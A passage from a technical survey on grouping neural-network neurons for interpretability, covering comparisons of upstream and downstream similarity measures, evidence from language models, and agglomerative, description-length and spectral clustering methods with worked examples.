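Nine runs of each setting gave 270 networks. They discarded the 21 that were less than 80% accurate, all of which had extreme regularisation, and kept the other 249. For comparison, they analysed 500 untrained networks in the preprint and 100 per architecture in the published version.

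For each layer and each measure, Lange and colleagues computed the similarity matrix on test images and searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score. The search could use up to 64 groups but rarely used more than six. Training mostly had little effect on the number of groups, so they attribute it more to the MNIST images than to anything the networks learned.

They then compared the groupings from every pair of measures within the same layer of the same network. They scored each pair by *element similarity*, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when one grouping largely predicts the other. Several other comparison scores gave qualitatively similar results.

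A low score could still be misleading, because one similarity matrix may have several very different groupings that are almost equally good. Lange and colleagues therefore also calculated the modularity score of each measure's best groups under the other measure. In the four-neuron example, the covariance groups score 0.5 on the covariance matrix, because they contain all the similarity between different neurons, and chance would put half of it there. The Hessian groups score −0.5 on the same matrix because they contain none of that similarity. The two groupings are therefore not near-ties, and the measures do disagree.

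### Agreement within families and disagreement between them

Upstream measures mostly agreed with one another, as did downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. The transfer test broadly confirmed this. Within each family, normalisation generally made little difference, while switching between covariance and gradients made a moderate difference.

The agreement within each family has a different origin. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so it is weak evidence of what the networks learned. Agreement among upstream measures emerged only with training. It was slight with weak regularisation of any kind and very strong with strong regularisation.

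Training also slightly increased the agreement *between* the families. One possible reason is that gradient descent links a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. In a linear network with one hidden layer, incoming weights W and outgoing weights V, the input-sensitivity matrix is WWᵀ and the output-sensitivity matrix is VᵀV, before taking absolute values. Very small gradient steps change both matrices by the same amount, so if both start near zero, they stay nearly equal and give the same groups. Such training would not produce the four-neuron network above, where the two matrices differ.

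With ReLU neurons, the link between similar incoming weights and similar outgoing weights is guaranteed only if the neurons are active on the same inputs. Neurons that are active on different inputs can therefore develop similar outgoing weights without similar incoming weights.

Lange and colleagues had made four predictions before the experiments, and they concluded that all four were wrong "to varying degrees":

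| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Dropout would lower the modularity score | Dropout raised it more than either penalty did |
| Weight decay would have little effect | Weight decay raised the score |
| An L1 penalty would raise the score | The effect was surprisingly weak and similar to that of weight decay |
| All eight measures would broadly agree | Upstream and downstream measures gave different groups |

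The third prediction came closest to being right. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, there was some evidence that an L1 penalty increased modularity under downstream measures, but slightly stronger penalties damaged the networks' performance.

### Dropout and near-copies

The dropout prediction failed because dropout made neurons redundant. Copies of a neuron reduce the noise that dropout adds. Suppose a single neuron supplies a signal s to the next layer, and dropout switches that neuron off half the time. Dropout normally doubles the surviving activations to keep the average unchanged, so the next layer receives either 2s or 0, and the variance is s². If four neurons carry the same signal and each supplies a quarter of it, the variance falls to s²/4. With a squared loss, this variance adds directly to the expected error, so training favours copies.

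Dropout raised the modularity score most under upstream measures, as we would expect if the copies carry the same information. Copies can still affect the output differently, as neurons 1 and 2 do in the example.

Lange and colleagues repeated the experiment with wider networks (two layers of 256 neurons) and deeper ones (five layers of 64). Dropout still raised the modularity score in the wider networks, but its advantage over the other penalties was much smaller. In the deeper networks, dropout had its largest effect on upstream measures in early layers and on downstream measures in later layers, so a researcher could reach opposite conclusions about which layers it affected most, depending on the measure.

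A researcher can check whether a high score after dropout reflects more than copies by keeping one neuron from each set of copies and repeating the clustering. If the blocks disappear, they consisted only of copies.

Language models also contain neurons with similar activations, but dropout may not be the cause. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports many apparent duplicates among the neurons that recur in separately trained models, including 105 that respond to the beginning-of-text marker. These models apply dropout to the output of the MLP layer rather than to individual neurons, so the calculation above does not apply directly.

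Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons' incoming and outgoing weights and found very few literal duplicates. They think this favours two explanations. The neurons may respond similarly to common features but differently to rare ones, or they may make partly independent estimates of the same thing, which the model combines into a more reliable estimate. Under the first explanation, a correlation dominated by common features could group neurons whose functions partly differ.

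### Opposite effects and absolute values

Absolute values can also hide whether a unit raises or lowers a token's probability. Gurnee and colleagues found GPT-2 neurons that raise the probability of a set of tokens, such as years, and others that lower it. The suppressing neurons are much more active when the next token is from that set, perhaps because they respond when such a token is plausible but uncertain. Neurons of both kinds may therefore be active in similar contexts even though their effects are opposite.

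Lange and colleagues' output sensitivity, like their activation Hessian, discards the sign, so it would count two neurons with opposite effects on the output as similar. If the neurons also have similar inputs, upstream and downstream measures could agree on grouping them together. Arora and colleagues often found neurons with similar input attributions but opposing effects on the output, and designed the combined similarity in *ADAG* to keep them apart.

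### Evidence from other networks

Lange and colleagues studied small networks on a simple task and clustered each layer separately, so they could not detect groups that span several layers. They also noted that digit classification may have no meaningful modular solution, because digits share many strokes and neurons that detect the same stroke could contribute to several answers. The main result held in the wider and deeper networks, but they thought the two kinds of measures might agree better in larger models trained on more structured tasks.

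No study appears to have directly replicated all eight measures in a large language model, but later work tests parts of the question in other ways.

The closest test used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained such networks on 11 cognitive tasks and compared two tasks that require different computations: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. They assigned each neuron to the task on which its activity varied more, then ablated each group. Their score is high if ablating each group harms performance on its own task but not on the other.

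Networks with softplus neurons, a smooth version of ReLU, scored 0.59, while networks with tanh neurons, whose activations level off at both ends, scored 0.00. Grouping neurons by response therefore predicted their effects in the softplus networks but not in the tanh networks.

The tanh networks still had separable functions. Saha and colleagues searched for new axes in activation space and ablated groups of these directions instead of groups of neurons. The score rose to 0.37 with rotated axes and to 0.47 when the axes did not have to be at right angles. This suggests that some disagreement between responses and effects comes from using individual neurons as the units. However, the directions were found by training with labels for both tasks, so unsupervised clustering might not find them.

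Researchers can also create response-based groups during training and see whether separate effects follow. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) trained a recurrent network to separate two mixed signals while reducing the information shared between two groups of neurons. The correlation matrix developed two clear blocks. The groups also began to specialise in different outputs, with a specialisation score of 0.173, compared with 0.021 in ordinary networks. The paper calls this specialisation moderate, and the score varied widely between networks (standard deviation 0.151).

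For language models, much of the evidence concerns single features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 sparse autoencoder features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They first listed the 20 tokens that each feature's direction most favours when projected directly onto the vocabulary. They then calculated two scores:

- The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list.
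- The *output score* measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of tokens on the list.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were higher in early layers and output scores in later ones, while features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. One feature in layer 8 fired on words such as *primary* but had almost no effect on the probability of producing them. A feature in layer 22 promoted *hair* but was not most active on that word.

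The two kinds of measure naturally give somewhat different groups in a model that predicts the next token, because a feature that promotes *hair* has to act before the word appears. Two features could promote *hair* after very different phrases, and so rarely fire together. A feature can also affect predictions much later in the text. Arora and colleagues found that in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token more than half the time.

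Choosing features by output score also improved steering, the practice of changing a model's output by amplifying a feature. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, it raised the score on a standard steering benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546, and in another layer from 0.387 to 0.470. Arad and colleagues did not cluster the features, but their results suggest that grouping features by the text that activates them is a poor way to find a group for steering. *From Input to Output* (2026) likewise found that in middle layers, neither the activating text nor a direct projection onto the vocabulary reliably described a feature's effect.

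Grouping features by description does not solve the problem either, because features with similar descriptions can respond to different inputs. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examined features whose automated descriptions contained the word *coffee*, and only five of them responded to *macchiato*.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report more favourable evidence in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Each task used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two problems by its effect on the difference between the answers' logits. To score highly, a neuron therefore had to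 respond to the change and influence the answer.

The top 0.1% of neurons selected for each task overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Intervening on one task's neurons reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

Shared vocabulary could produce some of this pattern, since problems about social reasoning mention people and feelings. Yet GPT-2, which can represent such words but cannot solve the reasoning tasks, showed only the broad division between language and the rest. In the larger models, neuron overlap also contained information beyond the similarity between prompts.

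These results show that in large models, the kind of problem can predict which neurons affect the answer. They do not show that clustering neurons by response and by effect would give similar groups, because Han and colleagues clustered tasks, not neurons, and their score combines both kinds of information. A direct test would cluster the same neurons separately by response and by effect, then compare the groups. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) proposes a similar comparison between groups based on weights and groups based on correlations. It uses the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of units belongs together, corrected for chance.

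### Which measure answers which question

The choice of measure depends on what the researcher wants to know:

| Question | Suitable measure | Answer in the four-neuron example |
|---|---|---|
| Which units carry the same information? | Correlation of activations | {1, 2} and {3, 4} |
| Which units depend on the same input values? | Input sensitivity | {1, 2} and {3, 4}, if a and b are the inputs |
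| Which units push the outputs in the same direction? | Output sensitivity, keeping the sign | {1, 3} and {2, 4} |
| Which units' effects on the loss depend on each other? | Activation Hessian, or joint ablation for large changes | {1, 3} and {2, 4} |
| Which units respond alike and have the same effects? | An upstream and a signed downstream measure, both high | No groups |

Upstream similarity is safer to use when compressing a network. Neurons 1 and 2 always have the same activation, so a researcher can delete neuron 2 and connect neuron 1 to both outputs without changing the result. This works for any activation function, as long as the activations are identical. Neurons 1 and 3 have the same outgoing weights, but replacing them with one neuron that receives a + b works only because the example is linear. With ReLU neurons, if a = 1 and b = −1, the output would be 1 before the merge and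 0 after it.

An effect-based measure is more suitable for steering or removing a behaviour, because the goal is to change what the model does. A response-based measure is more direct for monitoring whether a model has detected something in its input. Neither is enough to find a mechanism that works in stages, because the researcher also needs to know which units influence each other.

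## Agglomerative clustering: building a tree by merging pairs

After choosing a similarity measure, a researcher needs an algorithm to turn the table of pairwise similarities into groups. *Agglomerative clustering* starts with every unit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. The researcher can then use the groups from any stage as the final grouping.

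### The algorithm

The input is a distance for each pair of units, lower for more similar pairs. Müllner (2011), in *Modern hierarchical, agglomerative clustering algorithms*, sets out the standard procedure for N units:

1. Put each unit in its own group.
2. Find the two groups with the smallest distance between them.
3. Merge them, and record the pair and the distance.
4. Calculate the distance from the new group to every other group.
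5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until one group remains, which takes N − 1 merges.

The record of merges is a tree, or *dendrogram*. Its leaves are the units, and the height of each branch point is the distance at which two groups merged.

Step 4 needs a rule for the distance between groups, called the *linkage*. Let d(a, b) be the distance between units a and b, and let groups A and B contain n_A and n_B units. Four widely used linkages are:

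- **Single:** the smallest distance between a member of A and a member of B, min d(a, b)
- **Complete:** the largest such distance, max d(a, b)
- **Average:** the mean of all such distances, (1 / n_A n_B) Σ_a Σ_b d(a, b)
- **Ward:** (n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B)) × ‖c_A − c_B‖², where c_A and c_B are the average vectors of the two groups

The algorithm can update these distances without going back to the individual units. Under average linkage, for example, the distance from a merged group A ∪ B to a third group K is

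d(A ∪ B, K) = (n_A d(A, K) + n_B d(B, K)) / (n_A + n_B)

### Two trees from one matrix

Suppose four neurons have these distances, each equal to one minus their correlation:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **B** | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **C** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **D** | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |

Every linkage first merges A and B, which are 0.2 apart. Under single linkage, the distance from this pair to C is 0.3 (from B), which is less than the 0.4 between C and D, so C joins the pair. Under complete linkage, the distance from the pair to C is 0.5 (from A), so C merges with D instead.

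| Linkage | First merge | Second merge | Third merge | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | A and B at 0.2 | AB and C at 0.3 | ABC and D at 0.4 | {A, B, C} and {D} |
| Complete | A and B at 0.2 | C and D at 0.4 | AB and CD at 0.9 | {A, B} and {C, D} |

Under average linkage, the distance from AB to C is (0.5 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.4, which ties with the distance from C to D. Müllner counts either merge as valid, so two correct programs can return different trees for the same data.

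### Turning correlation into a distance

The simplest way to convert a correlation r into a distance is 1 − r, which is 0 for perfectly correlated units, 1 for uncorrelated units and 2 for perfect opposites. Researchers who want to treat opposites as alike use 1 − |r|.

Neither is a true distance, because a detour can be shorter than the direct route. If neuron B has a correlation of 0.71 with both A and C, and A and C are uncorrelated, the distance from A to C through B is 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.58, but the direct distance is 1. Van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, give alternatives that avoid this. One is √(2 − 2r), the straight-line distance between two units' activation records after each is shifted to a mean of zero and scaled to a length of one. Another is √(1 − r²), for when opposites should count as alike.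 *Pearson Distance is not a Distance* (2019) traces the square-root conversion to a 1966 result by John Gower.

The agglomerative algorithm does not need a true distance. Single and complete linkage depend only on the order of the distances, so 1 − r and √(2 − 2r) give the same merges at different heights. Under average linkage, the two measures can give different merges. In the example, √(2 − 2r) breaks the tie because it puts C at 0.887 from AB and 0.894 from D, so C joins AB, as it does under single linkage.

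### Why Ward linkage needs squared distances

Ward linkage merges the pair of groups that least increases the *within-group sum of squares*, the total squared distance of the units' vectors from their group's average. The formula above gives this increase. The units must be vectors because otherwise the groups would have no averages.

A program can calculate the increase from pairwise distances alone because, for a group of n vectors, the sum of squares equals the sum of all squared pairwise distances divided by n. This identity holds for straight-line (Euclidean) distances but not for distances in general.

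In the example, the squared distances between the scaled activation records are 2 − 2r, which is twice the values in the table. Merging A and B adds 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 to the sum of squares. Merging C and D would then add 0.4. Adding C to AB would raise that group's sum from 0.2 to (0.4 + 1.0 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.67, an increase of 0.47. Ward linkage therefore merges C and D, as complete linkage does.

Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, found that two functions in the statistical language R, both described as Ward's method, gave different outputs for the same input. One required squared distances, while the other took unsquared distances and squared them itself. Supplying unsquared distances to the first could produce a very different tree. The opposite mistake is easy to make with correlations, since 1 − r is already half a squared distance, and a program that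 squares it no longer minimises the within-group sum of squares.

The absolute version, 1 − |r|, is worse because there may be no set of vectors whose squared distances are proportional to it. A safe substitute is 1 − r², which is half the squared distance between the matrices xxᵀ and yyᵀ, where x and y are the scaled activation records.

Ward linkage also tends to produce groups of similar size. For the same distance between group averages, merging two groups of 100 units increases the within-group sum of squares 100 times as much as merging two single units. Murtagh and Contreras (2011), in *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering*, note that the resulting trees are more balanced, which is often convenient. But if a network has one large mechanism and several small ones, this tendency could split the large one. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues tested Ward linkage as an alternative to spectral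 clustering.

### Cutting the tree

To get a partition, the researcher cuts the tree at a chosen height or stops merging when a chosen number of groups remains. The meaning of a cut at 0.5 depends on the linkage. Under complete linkage, every pair within a group is at most 0.5 apart. Under single linkage, a chain of steps of at most 0.5 connects any two members of a group, though the two may be far apart. Under average linkage, the average distance between two groups was at most 0.5 when they merged, but some pairs may be further apart.

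Cutting a tree by height works only if heights never decrease from one merge to the next. The four linkages above guarantee this, but *centroid* linkage, which uses the distance between group averages without Ward's size factor, does not. If three points are all 1 apart, the first two merge at height 1, and their average is 0.87 from the third. The second merge is lower than the first, so a cut at 0.9 has no clear meaning.

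### The cost of storing every pair

The number of distances grows with the square of the number of units. Ten thousand units have about 50 million pairs, whose distances take up 400 megabytes at eight bytes each. The distances between the 105 billion pairs of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would need about 420 gigabytes, even at four bytes each. Müllner points out that changing any one distance can change the tree, so an algorithm that receives only distances has to read them all.

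The simple procedure is also slow. It searches the remaining pairs again before every merge, so the total work grows with the cube of the number of units. A faster method moves from a group to its nearest neighbour, then to that group's nearest neighbour, until it finds two groups that are each other's nearest neighbours. It can merge them immediately, even if a closer pair exists elsewhere. For the four linkages above, this gives the same tree if there are no ties, and the work grows with the square of the number of units.

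Saving memory is harder. *ParChain* (2021) describes programs that keep the distances on disk and load them in chunks, which reduces working memory but not the total data stored. With Ward linkage, a program can store one average vector per group and calculate distances as needed. Researchers can also cluster each layer separately or discard weak pairs in advance, but then they cannot find groups that depend on the missing pairs.

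### Chaining, early mistakes and unwanted trees

Single linkage can join very different units through a series of small steps, an effect called *chaining*. Suppose 21 neurons form a sequence in which neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, and each further step multiplies the correlation by 0.9. The first and last neurons have a correlation of only 0.12, but single linkage puts all 21 in one group at a height of 0.1. Teaching slides from Birkbeck, University of London, call such long, thin clusters "straggly".

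Chaining can also affect methods that aren't described as single linkage. Murtagh and Contreras explain that single linkage's groups at a given cut-off are the connected subgraphs left after removing every longer link. Deng and colleagues' modules and Engels and colleagues' Mistral clusters are also connected components, with extra limits on which features could be linked. Chaining probably explains why nearly all the Mistral features merged into one cluster when the similarity cut-off was much lower.

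Complete linkage measures the distance between two groups by their most distant pair, which prevents chains but can split a continuous sequence at an arbitrary point. Average linkage is less sensitive to any single pair, but it gives no simple guarantee about the members of a group.

Under every linkage, an early merge is permanent. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between neurons Q and R, 0.5 between P and Q and between R and S, 0.1 between P and R and between Q and S, and 0 between P and S. Complete linkage merges Q and R first. When two groups remain, one is a single neuron and the other has three, including a pair with a correlation of only 0.1. The groups {P, Q} and {R, S} would keep every within-group correlation at 0.5, but the algorithm cannot separate Q from R once they are merged. If the measured correlation between Q and R had been 0.49, perhaps because of a different sample of text,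 complete linkage would have found these better groups.

The algorithm also produces a tree whether or not the data have a hierarchy, since N − 1 merges always combine N items into one group. Much of the early work on these methods came from biological classification, where evolution gives a reason to expect a tree, but we have no similar assurance for neural networks.

A tree also simplifies the distances between units. If the distance between two units is the height at which they first share a group, then among any three units the two largest distances must be equal. The distances among neurons A, B and C in the first example are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so no tree can represent them exactly. In the complete-linkage tree, every pair with one neuron in {A, B} and the other in {C, D} has a distance of 0.9, although the original distances range from 0.3 to 0.9.

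### Early uses on neurons

*Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018) used Ward linkage because earlier methods required choosing the number of groups in advance. It described each hidden unit by a vector of its correlations with every input and output value. For a network that classified digits in 14-by-14-pixel images, each vector had 196 input correlations and 10 output correlations. The method treated two units with opposite correlations as having the same role, so before clustering it flipped the signs of some vectors to make them all as similar as possible.

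At the four-group level, one group responded to black pixels where a 6 would be drawn and to white pixels where a 7 would be. It was correlated positively with the output for 6 and negatively with that for 7. Another group divided into three at the next level. One of these three mainly affected the results for 5 and 6, and another was associated with 2.

A second network predicted the prices of taro, radishes and carrots from the previous 36 months of data. Its three main groups had similar correlations with the outputs but relied on different inputs. One group had a seasonal pattern, correlating strongly with prices from one month, one year, two years and three years earlier. Another used nearly all months about equally.

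The large number of inputs may have influenced these groups, because Ward linkage sums squared differences across all the correlations, and 196 inputs can easily outweigh 10 outputs. The output correlations also do not measure causal effects, because a unit can correlate with an output without influencing it. Watanabe acknowledged that there was no way to determine which clustering criterion best represents a trained network.

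In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) used average linkage to look for redundant neurons in two language models, BERT and XLNet. They treated each coordinate of the embeddings and of each layer's output as a neuron, which gave 9,984 neurons in BERT. Most later studies group MLP neurons instead. They recorded activations on about 44,000 tokens, used 1 − |r| as the distance and cut the tree at various heights. From each group they kept one neuron at random, and they trained classifiers on the kept neurons for 11 language tasks.

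Cutting the tree at a distance of 0.7 let Dalvi and colleagues discard 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without reducing average accuracy. But that distance corresponds to an absolute correlation of only 0.3, so many of the grouped neurons were far from identical. They describe the threshold as the maximum distance between any two members of a group, which is true of complete linkage but not of average linkage.

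The test also removed neurons only from the classifiers' input, not from BERT, so it shows that the remaining neurons contain enough information for these tasks, but not that BERT could run without the others. A random 15% of neurons might contain much of the same information, so measuring the benefit of clustering requires comparing its selection with a random one of the same size.

With a stricter cut at 0.3, about 95% of the groups contained only neurons from the same layer or adjacent layers. The residual stream probably contributes to this, because a coordinate tends to keep part of its value from one layer to the next. K-means and DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions of points, did not give noticeably different clusters.

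NeuroX, a Python toolkit for analysing neurons, implements agglomerative clustering. By default, it uses average linkage on the distance 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between two neurons, and cuts the tree at 0.5. The threshold applies to distance, so raising it produces larger groups. An alternative function in the toolkit should give identical results, according to its documentation. But it uses 1 − r, so two neurons with a correlation of −0.9 are 1.9 apart instead of 0.1. As a result, it will usually separate such a pair, which the default will usually group.

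### Clustering by description length

Bushnaq and colleagues used a different merging rule for the rank-one subcomponents of their 67-million-parameter language model. Because each subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix but a mechanism may involve several, they looked for groups of subcomponents that tend to be necessary at the same time.

The input to the clustering is *causal importance*, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the model's output depends on a subcomponent at a particular token. A value of zero means that the subcomponent can be ablated there without changing the output. Values above 0.01 count as important and the rest as unimportant. A group is important at a token if any of its members is, because the group can be safely removed only where every member can. Clustering on importance differs from clustering on ordinary co-activation, because a subcomponent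 can be active where the output does not depend on it.

The method looks for the grouping that gives the shortest description of what the model uses. Let k be the number of groups, s_i the number of tokens at which group i is important, and r_i the number of rank-one matrices in it. The cost is

L = Σ_i s_i (log₂ k + α r_i)

Each time a group is important, the description has to name it, which takes log₂ k bits, and include its matrices, each of which adds α to the length. Larger groups mean fewer names but include matrices that the model doesn't need at a given token. If α is set to 0, matrices add nothing to the length and everything merges into one group, as *Interpretability in Parameter Space* also found for an earlier version of this measure. If α is very high, only subcomponents that are almost always important together will merge.

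Suppose k = 10,000 and two subcomponents are each important at 100 tokens, 50 of them shared. Separately, they need 200 names and 200 matrices. The merged group is important at 100 + 100 − 50 = 150 tokens, so it needs 150 names and, at two matrices per token, 300 matrices. Merging saves 50 names of 13.3 bits each, or 664 bits, but adds 100 matrices, each of which lengthens the description by α. Merging therefore shortens the description if α is below about 6.6.

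In general, merging two rank-one subcomponents saves one name wherever both are important and adds one unnecessary matrix wherever exactly one is. If k is large enough for log₂(k − 1) to be almost equal to log₂ k, merging pays when

α < (tokens with both / tokens with exactly one) × log₂ k

Now suppose both subcomponents are important at s tokens, and let c be the share of one's tokens at which the other is also important. Both are important at cs tokens and exactly one at 2(1 − c)s, so the condition becomes

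α < [c / (1 − c)] × log₂(k) / 2

With 10,000 groups, the limit is about 6.6 for c = 0.5 and about 60 for c = 0.9. The first condition gives a much lower limit for a nested pair, such as *Monday* and days of the week in the earlier example. Both are active at 50 tokens and only one is active at 950. If causal importance followed the same pattern, they would merge only for α below 0.7.

For groups of any size, let s_ij be the number of tokens at which both are important, S the sum of all the s_i, and u = s_i + s_j − s_ij the count for the merged group. The full change in cost is

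ΔL = (S − s_i − s_j) log₂((k − 1) / k) + u log₂(k − 1) − (s_i + s_j) log₂ k + α[u(r_i + r_j) − s_i r_i − s_j r_j]

The paper's printed formula has s_ij in place of u. Taken literally, it would treat a merged group as important only where both of its parts are important, and would reward merging groups that the model never uses together. The count u follows from the paper's definition of a group's importance and leads to the paper's limit for α.

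The first term of ΔL is a small saving for every other group, because names can be shorter when there are fewer groups. The limits above ignore this term, but it can decide whether rare subcomponents merge. Suppose an average of 205 of 10,000 subcomponents are important at each token, and two of them are each important at 0.1% of tokens but never together. Over a million tokens, merging those two adds 2,000 unnecessary matrices, which take 13,200 bits at α = 6.6, but shortens the other groups' names by almost 30,000 bits in total. The merge lowers L, so a group of rare subcomponents may be a result of the formula rather than a sign that its members are related.

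At each step, Bushnaq and colleagues rank every possible merge by its change in the objective being minimized, then choose one at random with probability proportional to e^(−0.2J), where J is the merge's rank, starting at 0 for the best. The best merge has an 18% chance of being chosen, and the top five together have 63%. This randomness helps avoid poor groupings that a strictly greedy search could get stuck in, but the algorithm still cannot undo a merge.

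After merging everything, the algorithm returns to the step at which the change in cost crossed zero, so the user doesn't need to choose a height or a number of groups. The user still has to choose α, which has a similar effect on the size of the groups. Random choices can make the change in cost cross zero more than once, so the stopping point is not always unique.

Clustering only slightly improved how well decompositions from different random seeds matched. The average cosine similarity between a component and its best match was 0.28 for individual rank-one subcomponents and 0.32 for the larger components formed by clustering. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups, since most subcomponents were already interpretable. The subcomponents also seldom split into near-copies when the decomposition grew, so clustering had fewer duplicates to merge.

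## Spectral clustering and modularity: dividing a graph

Agglomerative clustering makes one permanent merge at a time. Other methods score complete divisions of the units and search for one that scores well. They treat the similarity matrix as a weighted graph, in which each unit is a node and the weight of the edge between two units is their similarity.

### The graph Laplacian

Let w_ij be the similarity between units i and j, leaving out each unit's similarity to itself. A unit's *degree* is the total weight of its edges:

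d_i = Σ_j w_ij

If W is the matrix of similarities and D the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal, the *graph Laplacian* is L = D − W. The four neurons in the first section formed two pairs, 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Their Laplacian, in which each similarity appears with a minus sign, is:

| | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.2 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| **3** | −0.9 | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
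| **2** | −0.1 | −0.2 | 1.1 | −0.8 |
| **4** | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.8 | 1.1 |

The Laplacian is useful because of one identity. Give each unit i a number f_i. Then

fᵀLf = Σ_(pairs i, j) w_ij (f_i − f_j)²

This sum is small if similar units have similar numbers. If no similarity is negative, it is zero only when every two units joined by an edge have the same number.

Suppose the graph consists of k groups with no edges between them. The sum is zero whenever the numbers are constant within each group, even if the constant differs between groups. The Laplacian therefore has k independent eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero (an eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor). These can be chosen so that there is one eigenvector per group, with 1 for the group's members and 0 for all other nodes.

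If we remove the four weak links in the example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1.6 and 1.8. The eigenvectors for zero are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), with entries in the order 1, 3, 2, 4. With the weak links restored, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.6, 1.86 and 2.14. There is only one zero because the graph is now connected, but the eigenvector for 0.6 is (1, 1, −1, −1), so the signs of its entries still separate the two pairs.

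The *normalised Laplacian* D⁻¹L divides each row of L by the unit's degree. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) relates it to a random walk that moves from unit i to unit j with probability w_ij/d_i and seldom leaves a good group.

### Cutting the graph

The most direct way to divide a graph in two is to minimise the total weight of the edges cut. This often separates a single unit from all the others. Suppose we add a fifth neuron whose only link is a similarity of 0.1 to neuron 1. Isolating it cuts a weight of 0.1, while separating the two pairs cuts 0.6.

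The normalised cut (n-cut), introduced earlier, corrects for this by dividing each group's lost weight by its *volume*, the sum of its members' degrees:

n-cut = Σ_groups (weight of edges leaving the group) / (volume of the group)

Isolating neuron 5 now gives an n-cut of 0.1/0.1 + 0.1/4.7 = 1.02, while dividing the neurons into {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4} gives only 0.6/2.6 + 0.6/2.2 = 0.50. For two groups, the n-cut equals the probability that a random walk in the first group leaves it at the next step, plus the same probability for the second. One printed version of the formula in von Luxburg's tutorial has an extra factor of ½, and with that factor the equality does not hold.

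Dividing by volume does not always prevent tiny groups. A group of neurons linked only to each other adds nothing to the n-cut, however small the group. Filan and colleagues occasionally got n-cuts near zero for this reason and retrained those networks.

Finding the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem instead. For two groups A and B, define

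- f_i = √(vol(B)/vol(A)) if unit i is in A
- f_i = −√(vol(A)/vol(B)) if unit i is in B

Substituting these values into the identity above gives fᵀLf = vol(V) × n-cut, where vol(V) is the volume of the whole graph. The values also satisfy Σ d_i f_i = 0 and Σ d_i f_i² = vol(V). The problem is hard because each f_i can take only two values. If we keep the two constraints but let each f_i be any real number, the f that minimises fᵀLf is the eigenvector of the normalised Laplacian with the second-smallest eigenvalue.

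This step loses nothing in the four-neuron example. The second eigenvector is 0.96 for neurons 1 and 3 and −1.04 for neurons 2 and 4, and its eigenvalue, 0.52, equals the n-cut of the two pairs. In general, the eigenvector's entries take many different values, and the researcher has to convert them into groups.

Spectral clustering can produce a division far from the best one. Von Luxburg cites an example from Guattery and Miller, a ladder-shaped graph with the rungs missing from one half. The best division cuts the two rails in the middle, but unnormalised spectral clustering always cuts lengthwise, through every remaining rung. With 100 rungs left, its score is 50 times worse than the optimum. Von Luxburg attributes the method's popularity to its simple linear algebra rather than the quality of its solutions.

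### From eigenvectors to groups

With more than two groups, the algorithm uses several eigenvectors at once. The version that Shi and Malik introduced in 2000 works as follows:

1. Build the graph and compute L and D.
2. Find the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹L with the smallest eigenvalues.
3. Write them as the columns of a table, so that each unit has a row of k numbers.
4. Treat each row as a point in k-dimensional space and group the points with *k-means*.

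K-means starts with k centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The result depends on the starting centres, so researchers run it several times and keep the best result. Filan and colleagues raised the number of starts from 10 to 100 for their ImageNet networks, whose groups were less stable.

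If the groups are clear, k-means can easily separate them using the rows of the eigenvector matrix. When the groups are completely disconnected, all members of a group have identical rows.

In *On Spectral Clustering* (2002), Ng, Jordan and Weiss proposed a variant that uses the symmetric matrix D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), whose largest eigenvalues correspond to the smallest ones of the normalised Laplacian. Its eigenvectors contain an extra factor of √d_i, so low-degree units lie close to the origin. They therefore rescale each unit's row of eigenvector entries to length 1 before applying k-means. In the ideal case, the groups then sit at k points in perpendicular directions. Von Luxburg prefers the Shi and Malik version because rescaling can magnify noise in the rows of weakly connected units.

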